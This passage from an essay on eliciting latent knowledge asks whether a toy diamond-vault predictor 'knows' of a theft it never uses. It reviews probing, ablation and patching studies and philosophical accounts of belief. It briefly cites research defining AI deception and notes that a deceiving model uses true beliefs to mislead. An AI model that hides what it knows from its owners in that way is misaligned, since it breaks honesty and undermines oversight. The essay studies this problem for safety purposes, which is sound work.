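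ŷ = h₁ − h₁h₂ + h₁h₂.

The second term removes the light of the stolen diamond and the third adds the light of the copy. Ablating h₂ changes both terms by the same amount, so the changes cancel and the forecast stays right. During a theft with the lamp on, blocking only the second term would give a forecast brightness of 2, and blocking only the third would give 0. Either change would raise the loss to 0.05. So ablation can make even the predictor that plainly uses the theft seem not to use it.

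In the comments on the 2022 Alignment Research Center post, Christiano gives a mathematical example of this difference, which he credits to Dan Kane. The determinant of a matrix is a sum of products of its entries. It can be 0 because every product contains a zero, or because nonzero products happen to cancel. To find out which, one can replace each nonzero entry with a random number. If the determinant is still 0, every product contained a zero; otherwise, nonzero products had cancelled. A researcher could similarly make small random changes to a network's nonzero weights. An unconnected unit would still have no effect on the output, whereas effects that had cancelled would no longer do so.

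A good explanation has to include the cancellation. The Alignment Research Center approach assumes by default that no hidden part of a network cancels another, and drops the assumption only when someone points out such a part. If an explanation left out how the two terms offset each other, their exact match would be very surprising. When the terms stand for the diamond and its copy, the explanation includes the theft. The case is less clear when h₂ reaches the output through two arbitrary weights, +2 and −2. The explanation would then have to include h₂, but could be complete without including the fact that h₂ represents theft.

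Effects can also cancel across scenes. Suppose half of the robbers leave a perfect copy and half leave nothing, and the predictor forecasts darkness after every theft. With the lamp on, it is wrong about the robbers who leave copies, who appear in 2.5% of scenes, so its average loss is 0.025. After ablation it never forecasts darkness, so it is wrong about the other robbers instead. They also appear in 2.5% of scenes, so the average loss is still 0.025.

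*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* gives two examples in which a wrong hypothesis passes the test because improvements on some inputs offset worse results on others, and notes that this tends to happen when the network's loss is relatively high. Comparing the images as well as the average loss solves the problem here, since ablation changes the forecast in every theft scene with the lamp on. This variant also distinguishes the explanation-based definition from Christiano's use condition, because the theft clearly explains the images but acting on it does not lower the predictor's average loss.

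If the predictor also forecast the reading of a scale under the pedestal and used h₂ only for that, ablating h₂ would still leave the images unchanged. The explanation of the images would still leave out the theft. The model would know of the theft only relative to a set of behaviors that included the scale forecast.

Suppose the copy looks perfect for nine frames, then clouds over and loses half its brightness in the tenth. The predictor uses h₁ for the first nine frames and h₁ × (1 − 0.5h₂) for the tenth. Replacing h₂ with its average leaves the loss at 0 for the first nine frames but raises it to about 0.011 for the tenth. Under the definition, the model therefore knows of the theft relative to all ten frames but not relative to the first nine. Since h₂ has the same value throughout, it is odd for the model's knowledge of the theft during the third frame to depend on whether somebody chose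 to include the tenth.

### Is it a record of theft for the model?

One can argue that the original predictor knows of the theft because its theft unit has most of what people want from a record. The unit is accurate in every scene and specific to thefts, since it doesn't respond to the lamp. It is also ready for use. If robbers stopped leaving copies, the predictor would only have to learn to use a signal it already has, while a predictor without the unit would have to learn to recognize a theft from the robber's movements.

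People also know many things that they don't use in a particular answer. Suppose a guard sees the swap, and somebody asks them what the next frame will show. The guard can answer "a diamond" by thinking only about the last frame. Nobody would take this as evidence that the guard didn't know about the theft.

The honest reporter that Christiano and colleagues hoped for also fits this view. If the predictor's Bayes net contains a variable for the theft, such a reporter can read that variable whether or not the forecast depended on it. An owner who wants to know about the diamond would surely want the reporter to disclose what it read.

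The opposing argument is that nothing in the predictor makes the unit a record of *theft*. Suppose someone rebuilt the predictor so that h₂ was 1 when there was no theft and 0 when there was one. The forecasts and their best explanation would stay the same. Only the probe would need to change, so that it answered "theft" when the unit was below 0.5. The probe, which people trained with their own labels, is therefore the only part that treats a high value as a theft. Demski wrote in *ELK Thought Dump* that the central problem of ELK is semantics, or how to ascribe meaning, and this unit has a meaning for the people who read it but no evident meaning for the model.

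By contrast, h₂ is connected in the predictor that forecasts darkness after a theft. That predictor treats a high value as a theft, so a wrong value makes its forecasts wrong. If someone reversed h₂, the predictor would forecast darkness on every ordinary day and miss every theft.

A record's causes can explain why it is informative without making it informative *to* the thing that contains it. The rings in a tree trunk, for example, carry accurate information about the tree's age because of what caused them, but few people would say that the tree knows how old it is. The same reasoning applies to the objection that the unit gets its meaning from its causes, because the robber's approach and the planned actions make it go up when there is a theft.

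The comparison with the guard is also weaker than it looks, because the guard could answer a different question a moment later, or call the police, without any change to the guard's brain. The original predictor can't use its theft unit until training or a person changes a weight, so the unit is available to whoever modifies the predictor. The guard is more like the predictor whose theft unit is constant in the scenes studied. That predictor would forecast darkness at the first theft it met, without any modification.

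## Do trained networks hold facts they do not use, and how can anyone tell?

The small predictor has an idle theft unit only because the example gives that unit a weight of 0. Experiments since 2020 show that training real networks often fails to remove information that their task gives them no reason to keep. Researchers have sometimes removed such information without any loss of performance. It is much harder to show that a network makes no use of a fact at all, and some well-known results look different now that researchers have better methods.

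### Information that the task did not require

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, made a property useless for a task and then checked whether networks encoded it anyway. The task was natural language inference, which means classifying whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it, or does neither. They took a standard collection of almost 400,000 sentence pairs and kept the about 70,000 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Since the tense never varied, it could not help a network distinguish between answers.

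They then trained a probe to distinguish past from present tense on separate sentences, where guessing is right half the time. For one type of network, the probe was 82.8% accurate when the network had been trained only on past-tense pairs, and 82.9% accurate when it had been trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. The networks also encoded whether a sentence's subject and object were singular or plural, again about equally well whether or not this could help with the task.

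In a second experiment, networks read two strings of a's and b's and decided whether they began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a c at a random place in half the strings. The c was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could detect whether a string contained one with accuracy considerably above chance. Smaller networks solved the task equally well but encoded the c less accurately, so networks with spare capacity may be more likely to keep irrelevant information.

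Ravichander and colleagues' results show that the task gave their networks no reason to encode tense. But they did not remove the tense information from the trained networks, so the networks' answers could still have depended on it in some unhelpful way. Later work has mostly supported the main finding, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* still cites it in late 2026.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found something similar in image classifiers. Their images showed shapes in different textures and colors, and each network learned to classify one of these features while the other two varied independently. Training made the relevant feature easier to decode and the irrelevant ones harder, but a probe could still decode the irrelevant ones with better than chance accuracy.

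Some of this information was there before training, because random weights scramble an image without destroying the information in it. In another set of images, each showing a large letter made of small copies of a different letter, a probe on an untrained network identified either letter more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% for guessing.

Useful features were not always easy to decode either. When shape and color both predicted the label perfectly, the networks favored color, and shape sometimes became *less* decodable than before training. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), a follow-up, reports the other biases its title lists. How clearly a network represents a theft is therefore a poor guide to how much the network relies on it.

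### Why training leaves unused information in place

The untrained networks suggest part of the answer, which is that a network starts with the information in its input and keeps it unless its computation removes it. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. Whatever enters the stream early stays there unless a later layer's output cancels it.

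A network may also contain a feature because of earlier training on another task. The networks in the tense experiment started with word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent words, from such training. When Ravichander and colleagues used random embeddings instead, the accuracy of the tense probe fell from about 83% to 63%. Much of the tense information therefore came from the earlier training.

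A language model can represent a fact at one point in a text and use it only much later, because the activations at one word can feed into predictions many words ahead. A character's profession, for example, might be irrelevant to the next word but essential to a prediction three paragraphs later. A researcher who looked only at the next word would conclude that the model doesn't use the fact.

Training also puts little pressure on a network to delete an unused feature, because the loss does not depend on it. But an unused feature takes up space that other features could use, which may be why the smaller networks encoded the c less well. In a large network, this effect can be very small.

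### Removing grammar from BERT

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed properties from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and measured the effect on its performance. They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the directions in the activations that the probe read, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe did clearly better than always guessing the most common label. BERT then predicted words from the altered activations of its last layer.

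Removing anything from a network might worsen its predictions, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly before any removal. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Guessing the most common label | Word accuracy, property removed | Word accuracy, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
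| Syntactic dependency | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe can identify the starts and ends of phrases fairly well from BERT's representations, yet removing this information slightly improved BERT's predictions. On this test, BERT seems to represent phrase boundaries without using them.

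But that test was easy, because the input included the word BERT had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, so that BERT had to infer it from context, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 57.3%. The effect was larger when they removed the information from the middle layers. So BERT seems to make some use of phrase boundaries, mostly before the last layer and mostly when the word is hidden.

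Later work has weakened some of the positive results. To remove syntactic dependencies, the grammatical relations between words in a sentence, the procedure deleted 738 directions from 768-dimensional activations. BERT stopped working, as expected after so large a deletion. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* and found that random removal did even more damage than targeted removal, so the original procedure gave no evidence that BERT used dependencies.

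They also tried two methods that remove only about one direction per label. With one of these, LEACE, accuracy fell to 86.8%, compared with 93.7% after random removal. BERT appears to use dependencies, but far less than the fall to 7% suggested.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues lacked the data to retest phrase boundaries. The null result for phrase boundaries is less exposed to this criticism, since excess damage would make a property look more useful than it is. However, the procedure removes only what a linear probe can find, so BERT could still have used the same information in a nonlinear form.

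### A network that matches brackets

In natural language, it is hard to say exactly which facts a task requires. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) avoided this difficulty in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* by training small transformers on sequences of nested brackets, such as ([{}]). To close a bracket correctly, the network has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. It could do this without tracking the depth, the number of brackets currently open.

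The networks still encoded depth. A probe's estimates correlated with the true values at 0.67, but ablating the depth signal did not lower accuracy in the harder versions of the task. The researchers also probed for the distance between two brackets in the nesting structure. Removing the two main directions of that signal did not lower accuracy, whereas removing two random directions lowered it by about 20 percentage points.

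The networks instead relied on attention, the operation a transformer uses to bring information from one position in a sequence to another. When the researchers stopped a network from attending to the matching open bracket, its accuracy fell by about 97 points, compared with about one point when they blocked attention to a random position.

Sharma and colleagues concluded that the attention mechanism probably does use depth and distance. When they also removed the probes' directions from the queries and keys, the vectors that a transformer compares to determine where to attend, the share of attention on the correct bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89, from close to 1.

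The most likely reason for the conflict is that the first ablation came too late. The probes read the output of the last layer, and by then the network had already found its bracket. The second result isn't conclusive either, because removing at least 8 dimensions from vectors in a very small network may do general damage.

### Thinking about aquariums

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment on much larger models, Anthropic's Claude series. Researchers prompted a model to write out a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". In a comparison condition, they told it *not* to think about the word. They measured how closely the model's activations matched a direction associated with the word, using other words as a baseline.

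Every model represented the word more strongly when instructed to think about it. Most also represented it above the baseline when instructed not to. The difference usually appeared in the second half of the network and shrank toward the end. The signal fell back to the baseline by the final layer in Claude Opus 4.1, but not in the older Claude 3 models.

The mere presence of the word in the prompt doesn't seem to explain the difference. Statements such as "I often think about aquariums" and their negations produced a much smaller difference or none.

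The version of the paper on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread concludes that the fading signal has effectively no effect on the model's output. This goes slightly beyond the measurement, because the experiment did not ablate the signal, which could have influenced other parts of the network before it faded. Still, the prompt had already fixed the sentence, so the signal could have changed little.

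A representation that has no effect on one output may determine another. In a related experiment, researchers added a direction for a word such as "bread" while a model read an unrelated sentence. When asked what word it was thinking about, the model could often name "bread" or something close to it, and it could still copy the sentence exactly.

### Intermediate answers that come too late

Language models sometimes work out only half of an answer. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". To answer, a model must first identify John Lennon and then recall that his spouse was Yoko Ono. The researchers collected cases in which a model could answer each half separately but got the whole question wrong.

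They looked for the intermediate answer with activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run of a network with one from another run. They took activations from the end of "the performer of Imagine" and inserted them into a prompt designed to make the model describe them. The description included the intermediate answer in 41% to 78% of the failed cases, depending on the model.

Biran and colleagues suspected that the model had found the intermediate answer too late. Early layers identify Lennon, but the remaining layers may not contain the fact about his spouse. To test this, they took an activation from a later layer, put it back into an earlier one and let the model continue, which gave it a second pass through the layers in between. This corrected between 32% and 66% of the failures. They counted a failure as corrected if any pair of layers worked, so these figures assume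 the best pair is chosen in hindsight.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found a more specific cause in a transformer they trained from scratch on invented facts. The training data included all the single facts and some two-step combinations, but the network never learned to answer two-step questions whose second fact had appeared only on its own. Its lower layers produced the correct intermediate answer, but its upper layers could not use it to find the final one. When the network was trained on single facts, the lower layers had already found the final answer, so the upper layers had learned only to pass an answer along.

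Training the upper layers further on the single facts, supplied as internal activations, greatly improved the results. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) had also found that the intermediate answer failed to connect the two steps. To remedy this, it added training examples in which the network repeats the intermediate item. In both studies, the representation existed before the network learned to use it.

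Questions with more than two steps do not fit the picture of a model working through one step after another. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the final answer could become decodable before the intermediate ones with three or four steps, but they found no such reversal with two. They think models recall many related facts at once and then select among them, so a failure can mean that the model recalled too little or selected badly. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) still lists late intermediate answers as a cause of failure on two-step questions.

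Recent models still have this problem. According to *ImplicitHop* (2026), models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families combined two facts from memory only 37% to 64% of the time with their written reasoning switched off, although they knew every fact. With four facts, they succeeded at most 12% of the time. When the prompt supplied the facts, they succeeded at least 94% of the time with up to three facts.

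A model may use an intermediate answer even when its final answer is wrong. Biran and colleagues found signs that important information traveled from the first half of the question to the end in 71% to 95% of failures. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three small models that knew nearly all the individual facts but could combine only about half of 20 pairs. They typically failed by giving the intermediate answer, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. An explanation of that output would have to include Denmark, so the model did use the fact, though in the wrong way.

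The correct *final* answer can also be present in a model that gives a wrong one. In one condition of *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the last layer recovered the right answer in 73.9% of the cases the model got wrong, choosing from about 50 answers. That answer is closer to an unused fact, though the result alone shows only that the information was available.

### Names that do not come out

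Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Before the Word*, looked for a network equivalent of having a word on the tip of one's tongue. The study tested whether three small language models could name 200 everyday objects from their descriptions. It focused on cases where a model failed to produce the name but, when given the name, could pick the right description from four options.

Across all the objects, the activations after a description resembled those for the correct name much more than those for ten comparable names. Copying the activations from a description into a prompt without one also made the correct name more probable. So the models seemed to encode something about the name before they produced it.

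The study compared items the model failed to name with similar items it had named. Resemblance to the correct name did not differ significantly between the two groups. But copying the activations helped less for the failed items, by 1.5 to 2.5 nats, so it raised the probability of the name by a factor about 5 to 12 times smaller. Cárdenas Piepereit interprets this to mean that the name information was reduced but not absent.

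This is weaker evidence for an unused fact than it may seem. A model that does use the information might still fail to produce a name because the information is too faint. The comparison also used only 15 to 34 pairs of items per model, and copying the activations for the whole description is close to giving the model the description itself. Copying a single activation halfway through the network had a small effect.

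### Backup components

An ablation can fail to show that a network uses a signal because another component takes over. The duplicated theft units were a simple example, but real networks can also contain components that become active only after the ablation. Wang and colleagues found such components in GPT-2 small in their 2023 study, *Interpretability in the Wild*. When they disabled the attention heads that copied the right name into the model's answer, other heads copied it instead.

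The vault's predictor can show how this hides a signal's role. Suppose that robbers leave nothing behind, and that the predictor computes

ŷ = h₁ − h₁ × (h₂ + h₃).

The backup unit h₃ separately computes whether there is a theft and subtracts h₂, so h₃ = T − h₂. Normally h₂ already equals T and the backup is 0. If a researcher replaces h₂ with its average of 0.1, the backup becomes T − 0.1, the two still add up to T, and the forecast does not change. Ablating only the backup also leaves the forecast unchanged, because the backup was already 0.

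The researcher can reveal what h₂ does by replacing it while holding h₃ at its value from the normal run. The loss then rises from 0 to 0.045. In general, the effect of removing a signal depends on whether the rest of the network is allowed to react.

Elazar and colleagues found something similar in BERT. When they removed information about coarse parts of speech from any one of the first seven layers but left the input words unmasked, probes on later layers recovered most of it, with accuracy only 6 to 13 points lower than usual. BERT may have rebuilt the information from the surrounding words, or from traces that the linear removal procedure missed.

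Sharma and colleagues found an alternative route in a network that matched verbs to their subjects. In three of four training runs, blocking one connection in the second layer's attention reduced the network to guessing. In the fourth, it did not, because some of the information also traveled through the first layer. When both routes were blocked, performance collapsed. A researcher who studied only the fourth network's second layer could have badly underestimated how much that network relied on the subject.

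### Dormant pathways

An intervention can also make an unused fact look used. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how this can happen when researchers patch activations along a chosen direction instead of replacing whole units. The patch can activate a pathway that plays no part in the network's normal behavior.

Their argument carries over to the original predictor, where the robber leaves a perfect copy and the theft unit has no connection to the image. Add a third unit, d, which is connected to the image but is 0 in every scene:

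ŷ = h₁ + 0 × h₂ − 2 × d.

The forecast is still always correct. Suppose a researcher patches the value along a direction that mixes h₂ and d equally from a theft scene into an ordinary scene. In the theft scene h₂ is 1 and d is 0, and in the ordinary scene both are 0. The patch sets both units to 0.5. With the lamp on, the forecast becomes 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0, and the diamond disappears from the image.

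Patching h₂ alone would change nothing, and neither would patching d alone, since d is 0 in both scenes. Patching along the mixed direction darkens the picture because it moves information from h₂, which the image ignores, into d, which is normally inactive. The predictor therefore only appears to use its record of the theft. Researchers might well choose this mixed direction, because some methods search for whichever direction has the desired effect on the output.

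Makelov and colleagues reported the same effect in real language models, in both the name-copying task and factual recall. One check is to split the direction into a part that can affect later layers and a part that can't, and patch only the first part. In the example, only d remains, and the effect vanishes.

In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that this definition of an illusion is too broad because it also covers intuitive and desirable explanations, so the check could reject good ones. They also attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their interventions.

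The objection has some force. A network may spread one feature over many units, only some of which matter to the next layer, so failing the check does not prove that the network ignores a feature. But the toy example is simple arithmetic, and it shows that even if patching a "theft direction" changes an image, the predictor may not normally use its record of the theft.

### What a null result supports

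In the two-unit predictor, we can prove that the theft unit is unused because its weight is 0. Such a proof is rarely possible in a large network. In a transformer, anything in the residual stream is available to all later layers, and their weights are rarely exactly 0, so researchers have to rely on interventions and a limited set of examples.

Suppose researchers ablate a theft signal in 300 randomly chosen theft scenes and the predicted image never changes. They can then be 95% confident that the ablation would change the image in fewer than about 1% of scenes of that kind. This limit doesn't apply to kinds of scenes they didn't sample, such as thefts in the dark, or to outputs they didn't measure, such as the reading of the scale under the pedestal.

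Even for the scenes and images tested, the reliability of the result depends on how well the intervention worked. The researchers should show that a probe can no longer recover information about the theft afterward, that they intervened early enough, and that no other part of the network compensated. They should also show that the same kind of intervention changes the image when applied to a signal the predictor is known to use. If all this holds, they can say they found no use of the theft information for these outputs on these inputs.

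An explanation-based definition needs a claim of just this form, because it too is relative to a stated set of behaviors.

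## Must a fact be used in order to be known?

Suppose researchers have made all these checks and are confident that a predictor does not use its theft unit. More experiments would not settle whether the predictor knows about the theft, because that depends on whether knowing a fact requires using it, as Christiano's use condition says.

### A map on a sunken ship

A strict use requirement does not easily account for records that nobody ever acts on. Flint (2021) ran into this problem in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* while looking for a physical definition of knowledge.

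Flint considered defining knowledge as whatever produces effective action toward a goal, and applied this to a self-driving go-kart. The go-kart sees a right turn through its camera and begins to steer for it. If the world were frozen at that moment and the right turn replaced with a left one, the go-kart would take the left turn worse than if it had been approaching a left turn all along, because it has partly committed to going right. Flint treated this drop in performance, over many such replacements, as a measure of the knowledge the go-kart had accumulated. A simpler go-kart, which drives straight until it bumps into a wall, shows no drop. Adding a hard drive that records data from many sensors doesn't change how this go-kart drives, so it still has no knowledge by this measure. Flint thought it should count as knowing less than the go-kart that plans its turns.

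The theft unit would fail this test too. Suppose we freeze the vault just after the swap and put the original diamond back. The predictor forecasts the same image with either diamond in the vault, and both forecasts are correct.

Flint gave up the definition because of another example, in which a sailing ship makes an accurate map of a coastline but sinks before anyone can share it. No action ever depends on the map, so it doesn't count as knowledge under the test. Yet anyone who had boarded the ship would have seen an accurate map being drawn, and Flint thought it would be strange to deny that it was knowledge just because nobody used it later. Flint concluded that we should be able to recognize knowledge that accumulates without ever being used, or else understand why we can't.

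The hard drive and the map are both accurate records that nobody acts on, so use cannot explain why the map seems to be knowledge and the drive does not. In a comment on the post, Charlie Steiner suggested that people expect maps to be legible to somebody nearby, and so count them as knowledge before seeing anyone read them. A drive full of raw sensor data takes much more work to interpret. The theft unit resembles the map because a single number already sums up what the robber did. But sailors know how to read maps, while nobody can read the theft unit until they find out what it stands for.

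The map is also weak evidence about what a *predictor* knows. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) warn against confusing a model's knowledge with what people can learn from the model. People can learn about passing animals from tracks in the snow, though the snow knows nothing about them. Similarly, a map may hold unused knowledge of the coast without the ship knowing anything about it.

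### Beliefs that never come up

People are a better comparison, because they clearly know many things they don't use. Someone may go for years without thinking about their mother's maiden name and still know it. Smithies, in the blog post *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, describes beliefs as standing dispositions that persist through dreamless sleep. If knowing a fact required acting on it, people would lose most of their knowledge every night. But a disposition can exist without being exercised, just as a glass can be fragile and never break.

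The best case for something like a use requirement comes from states that are cut off from the rest of a person's mind. Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, calls them subdoxastic states, which help to cause beliefs but are not beliefs themselves. In one of Stich's examples, people saw two copies of a random pattern of dots, one with each eye. When the experimenter had shifted part of one copy sideways, some dots seemed to stand in front of the others. The viewers' brains must have registered the shift, but the viewers could not report it, and Stich thinks it intuitively clear that they had no belief about it.

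Stich says that such states lack two features of beliefs. People usually have access to their beliefs, so they can report them and become conscious of them. Beliefs are also "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that almost any belief can combine with others to support almost any further belief. The philosopher Gareth Evans made a related point in 1981, describing a belief as being at the service of many different projects. A guard who believes that the diamond is gone can call the police, warn the owner or refuse to bet that it is still there. Citing Evans, Budding (2025) notes in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that speakers, by contrast, use their unspoken grasp of grammar mostly in particular circumstances, such as forming sentences.

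For both Stich and Evans, the information must be available to the person, but the person need not use it. Stich describes access in terms of what *would* happen if somebody asked, and for Evans a belief can serve many projects that its owner never takes up. The mother's maiden name is therefore a belief even if the person is making no use of it. Use is also not sufficient for belief, because in the dots example the brain uses the shift every time it produces the impression of depth, yet the person has no belief about the shift.

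Smithies argues against Stich that access matters more than inference. Suppose a person would judge a rule of grammar to be true if they considered it, but draws no conclusions from it. Smithies thinks this person believes the rule and is being irrational. Smithies thinks someone who draws conclusions from the rule but has no disposition to judge it true does not believe it. Smithies means conscious access, so on this view no predictor without conscious experience could have a belief, however it used its theft unit. But this view also requires only a disposition to judge, which the believer may never exercise.

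### Can anything read the theft unit?

The original theft unit fails the test of availability, since the predictor cannot use it until a weight changes.

It would be different if the predictor could also answer a question about the scale under the pedestal. Let q be 1 when someone asks whether the scale will register a disturbance, and 0 otherwise. The predictor's answer is

r = q × h₂.

If nobody has ever asked, q has always been 0 and the theft unit has never affected an output. But if someone asks during a theft, the answer changes from 0 to 1 without any weight changing. This case is much closer to that of the person who hasn't thought about their mother's maiden name for years.

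John Wentworth, another commenter on Flint's post, described a way of thinking about knowledge that makes the difference precise. Imagine a medieval smith who would like to treat two kinds of iron differently. Without information that distinguishes them, the smith has to treat both in the same way. With a note saying which is which, the smith *can* treat them differently, but does not have to. So information removes a constraint on what an agent can do, whether or not the agent takes advantage of it. In the original predictor the constraint is still there, because for any brightness F,

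output(F, theft) = output(F, no theft).

The predictor that can answer about the scale is free of this constraint when q is 1.

Even so, this predictor can use its theft unit for only one purpose. It cannot combine information about the theft with other information to work out where the robber is going or whether to sound an alarm. Evans's standard requires use in more than one project, and Stich's requires many possible inferences. A theft unit that several other processes could read and combine with their own information would come closer to meeting both standards.

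Stich also makes an exception for blocked access. If a psychological mechanism stops a person from reporting a state they could otherwise report, we may still be willing to call that state a belief, as psychoanalysts do with unconscious beliefs. Stich thinks we would be much more reluctant to call a state a belief if it is inaccessible by nature. If a predictor had a working connection from its theft unit to an answer, but another component suppressed that connection, the unit would be a better candidate for knowledge than the original theft unit, which has no such connection.

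### Standards written for language models

Philosophers have recently adapted these ideas to language models, often in testable form. Most of their standards require a model to actually use a fact in order to know it, though they do not all define use the same way.

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding proposes criteria for when activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform a stated task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. Harding tests for use with an ablation, which must make the property harder to read for every successful probe that might plausibly resemble how the rest of the network reads it.

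The theft unit does not meet the use criterion when the task is to predict images, because removing the information does not make the predictions worse. It could meet the criterion when the task is to answer questions about the scale. Harding also says that a representation is incorrect when it leads the rest of the network to process the input as though it had a property it lacks. An unconnected theft unit with the wrong value would not affect the rest of the network, so it would not count as incorrect in this sense. However, Harding offers these criteria as building blocks, not as necessary and sufficient conditions, and wants them to explain how a model performs a task. They imply that the theft unit does not help to explain the images, which is a narrower claim than that the predictor does not know about the theft.

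Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, objects to tying representation to a particular task. Someone's map of Toronto should help to explain how they get from any point in the city to any other, not just how they made one trip. The same objection applies to an explanation-based definition on which a predictor knows of a theft relative to ten frames but not relative to nine.

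Yetman's own account separates being able to use information from using it. The system must be able to exploit the information in a way that fits its content, so a map that someone can use only to soak up spilled milk would not qualify. Exploiting the information must also enable reliable behavior related to the feature, and the state must play a causal part in that behavior. The unconnected theft unit carries information but plays no part in any behavior, so it does not qualify as a representation under these conditions. But Yetman claims only that the conditions are jointly sufficient, not that they are necessary or unnecessary, so the theft unit might still qualify on other grounds.

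Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, are concerned with belief in particular. They look for a mechanism that marks sentences as true or false inside a language model, and judge it by four standards:

- accuracy, on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs
- coherence, so that a sentence and its negation get opposite values, for example
- uniformity across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers
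- use, meaning that the model tends to use the mechanism as one would expect of beliefs when it produces its output.

They have good reason not to rely on accuracy alone. In earlier work, they tested probes that seemed to read a model's beliefs with more than 80% accuracy on common facts. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had apparently picked up something that coincided with truth in the original sentences but not in the negated ones.

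Researchers can test whether a model uses a fact by pushing its activation for that fact toward "false" and seeing whether its answers get worse in a sensible way. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a model asked what to take out in the rain. If changing its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" makes it recommend a newspaper instead of an umbrella, that is evidence of use. The test is hard to apply in general because the effect of a belief depends on what else the model is doing. For example, a model trying to deceive would use the same true belief in the opposite way from one trying to tell the truth.

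The theft unit is perfectly accurate, but it covers only one subject and the predictor never uses it. Since a representation can meet these standards to different degrees, the theft unit is only weakly belief-like, rather than definitely not a belief. The use standard applies to what the model tends to do with the mechanism, so it seems to allow individual beliefs that the model never acts on. Suppose a model constantly used a general mechanism for marking sentences as true, and marked "the robber took the diamond" as true without ever acting on that sentence. That mechanism would still meet the standard, but the original theft unit has no such mechanism behind it.

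Budding defends a weaker kind of knowledge, called tacit knowledge, using an account that the philosopher Martin Davies published in 1990. Davies mainly requires that a single state or mechanism inside the system underlie many related input-output pairs. For example, a model might answer "Paris" to many differently worded questions about where the Eiffel Tower is. If it has memorized each answer separately, it only conforms to the fact, but if one internal factor produces all the answers, it may know the fact tacitly. In that case, changing the factor should change all the answers.

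Budding's evidence is a 2022 experiment in which Meng and colleagues edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edit usually still worked when the prompt was reworded, and it mostly left unrelated facts unchanged. A later study found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well, so it is less clear that Meng and colleagues had found where the model stored the fact.

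The unconnected theft unit does not meet Davies's condition because it does not underlie any output. If the predictor used the unit to forecast images, scale readings and alarms in many different robberies, the unit would be a good candidate for the common factor. It would still not be a belief by Evans's standard if the predictor could use it only in those fixed ways. An ordinary belief has to be widely available for use, even if it never affects anything, whereas tacit knowledge in Davies's sense must play a causal role but need not be widely available.

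Ward and colleagues' 2023 account of belief refers only to behavior, as *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) notes when using it to define deception. As *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) restates the account, an agent believes a statement if it acts as though it observes that the statement is true, and would act differently if it observed that the statement was false. If the agent would respond the same way in both cases, its behavior does not reveal what it believes about the statement.

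The original predictor shows the same image whether or not there is a theft, so this account cannot identify any belief about the theft. It also identifies none in a predictor with no theft unit. This is a sensible limit on what an observer can infer from behavior, but it doesn't prove that the two predictors know equally little.

Ward and colleagues' account also differs from an explanation-based definition when a theft has two effects on the image that cancel each other out. An explanation of the image may have to mention the theft, but the image never varies with it, so the account again identifies no belief. Duplicate theft units cause no difficulty, because the test changes what the agent observes instead of removing one unit at a time.

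### Usable by what, and after how much change?

These arguments suggest a middle position: to know a fact, a model must be able to use it but need not ever do so. This position allows for beliefs that never come up, and it explains why the shift in the dots is not a belief. But it is hard to say what "able to use" means for a network.

Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, a review of ideas about representation in several fields, separate four questions about an internal state: whether it carries information, whether that information is useful for the system's goals, whether it is in a usable format, and whether the system actually uses it. They point out that a state can meet the first three conditions without being used. For example, a rat could have an easily readable record of something relevant to its goals, but the record might never affect its behavior.

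The theft unit carries information in about the most usable format possible. The information is useless for predicting images if the copy is perfect, but very useful for protecting the diamond. But the unit is unconnected, so its format is not enough to make it available. Baker and colleagues note that one part of a system can't use a state in another part if that state has no way to influence it.

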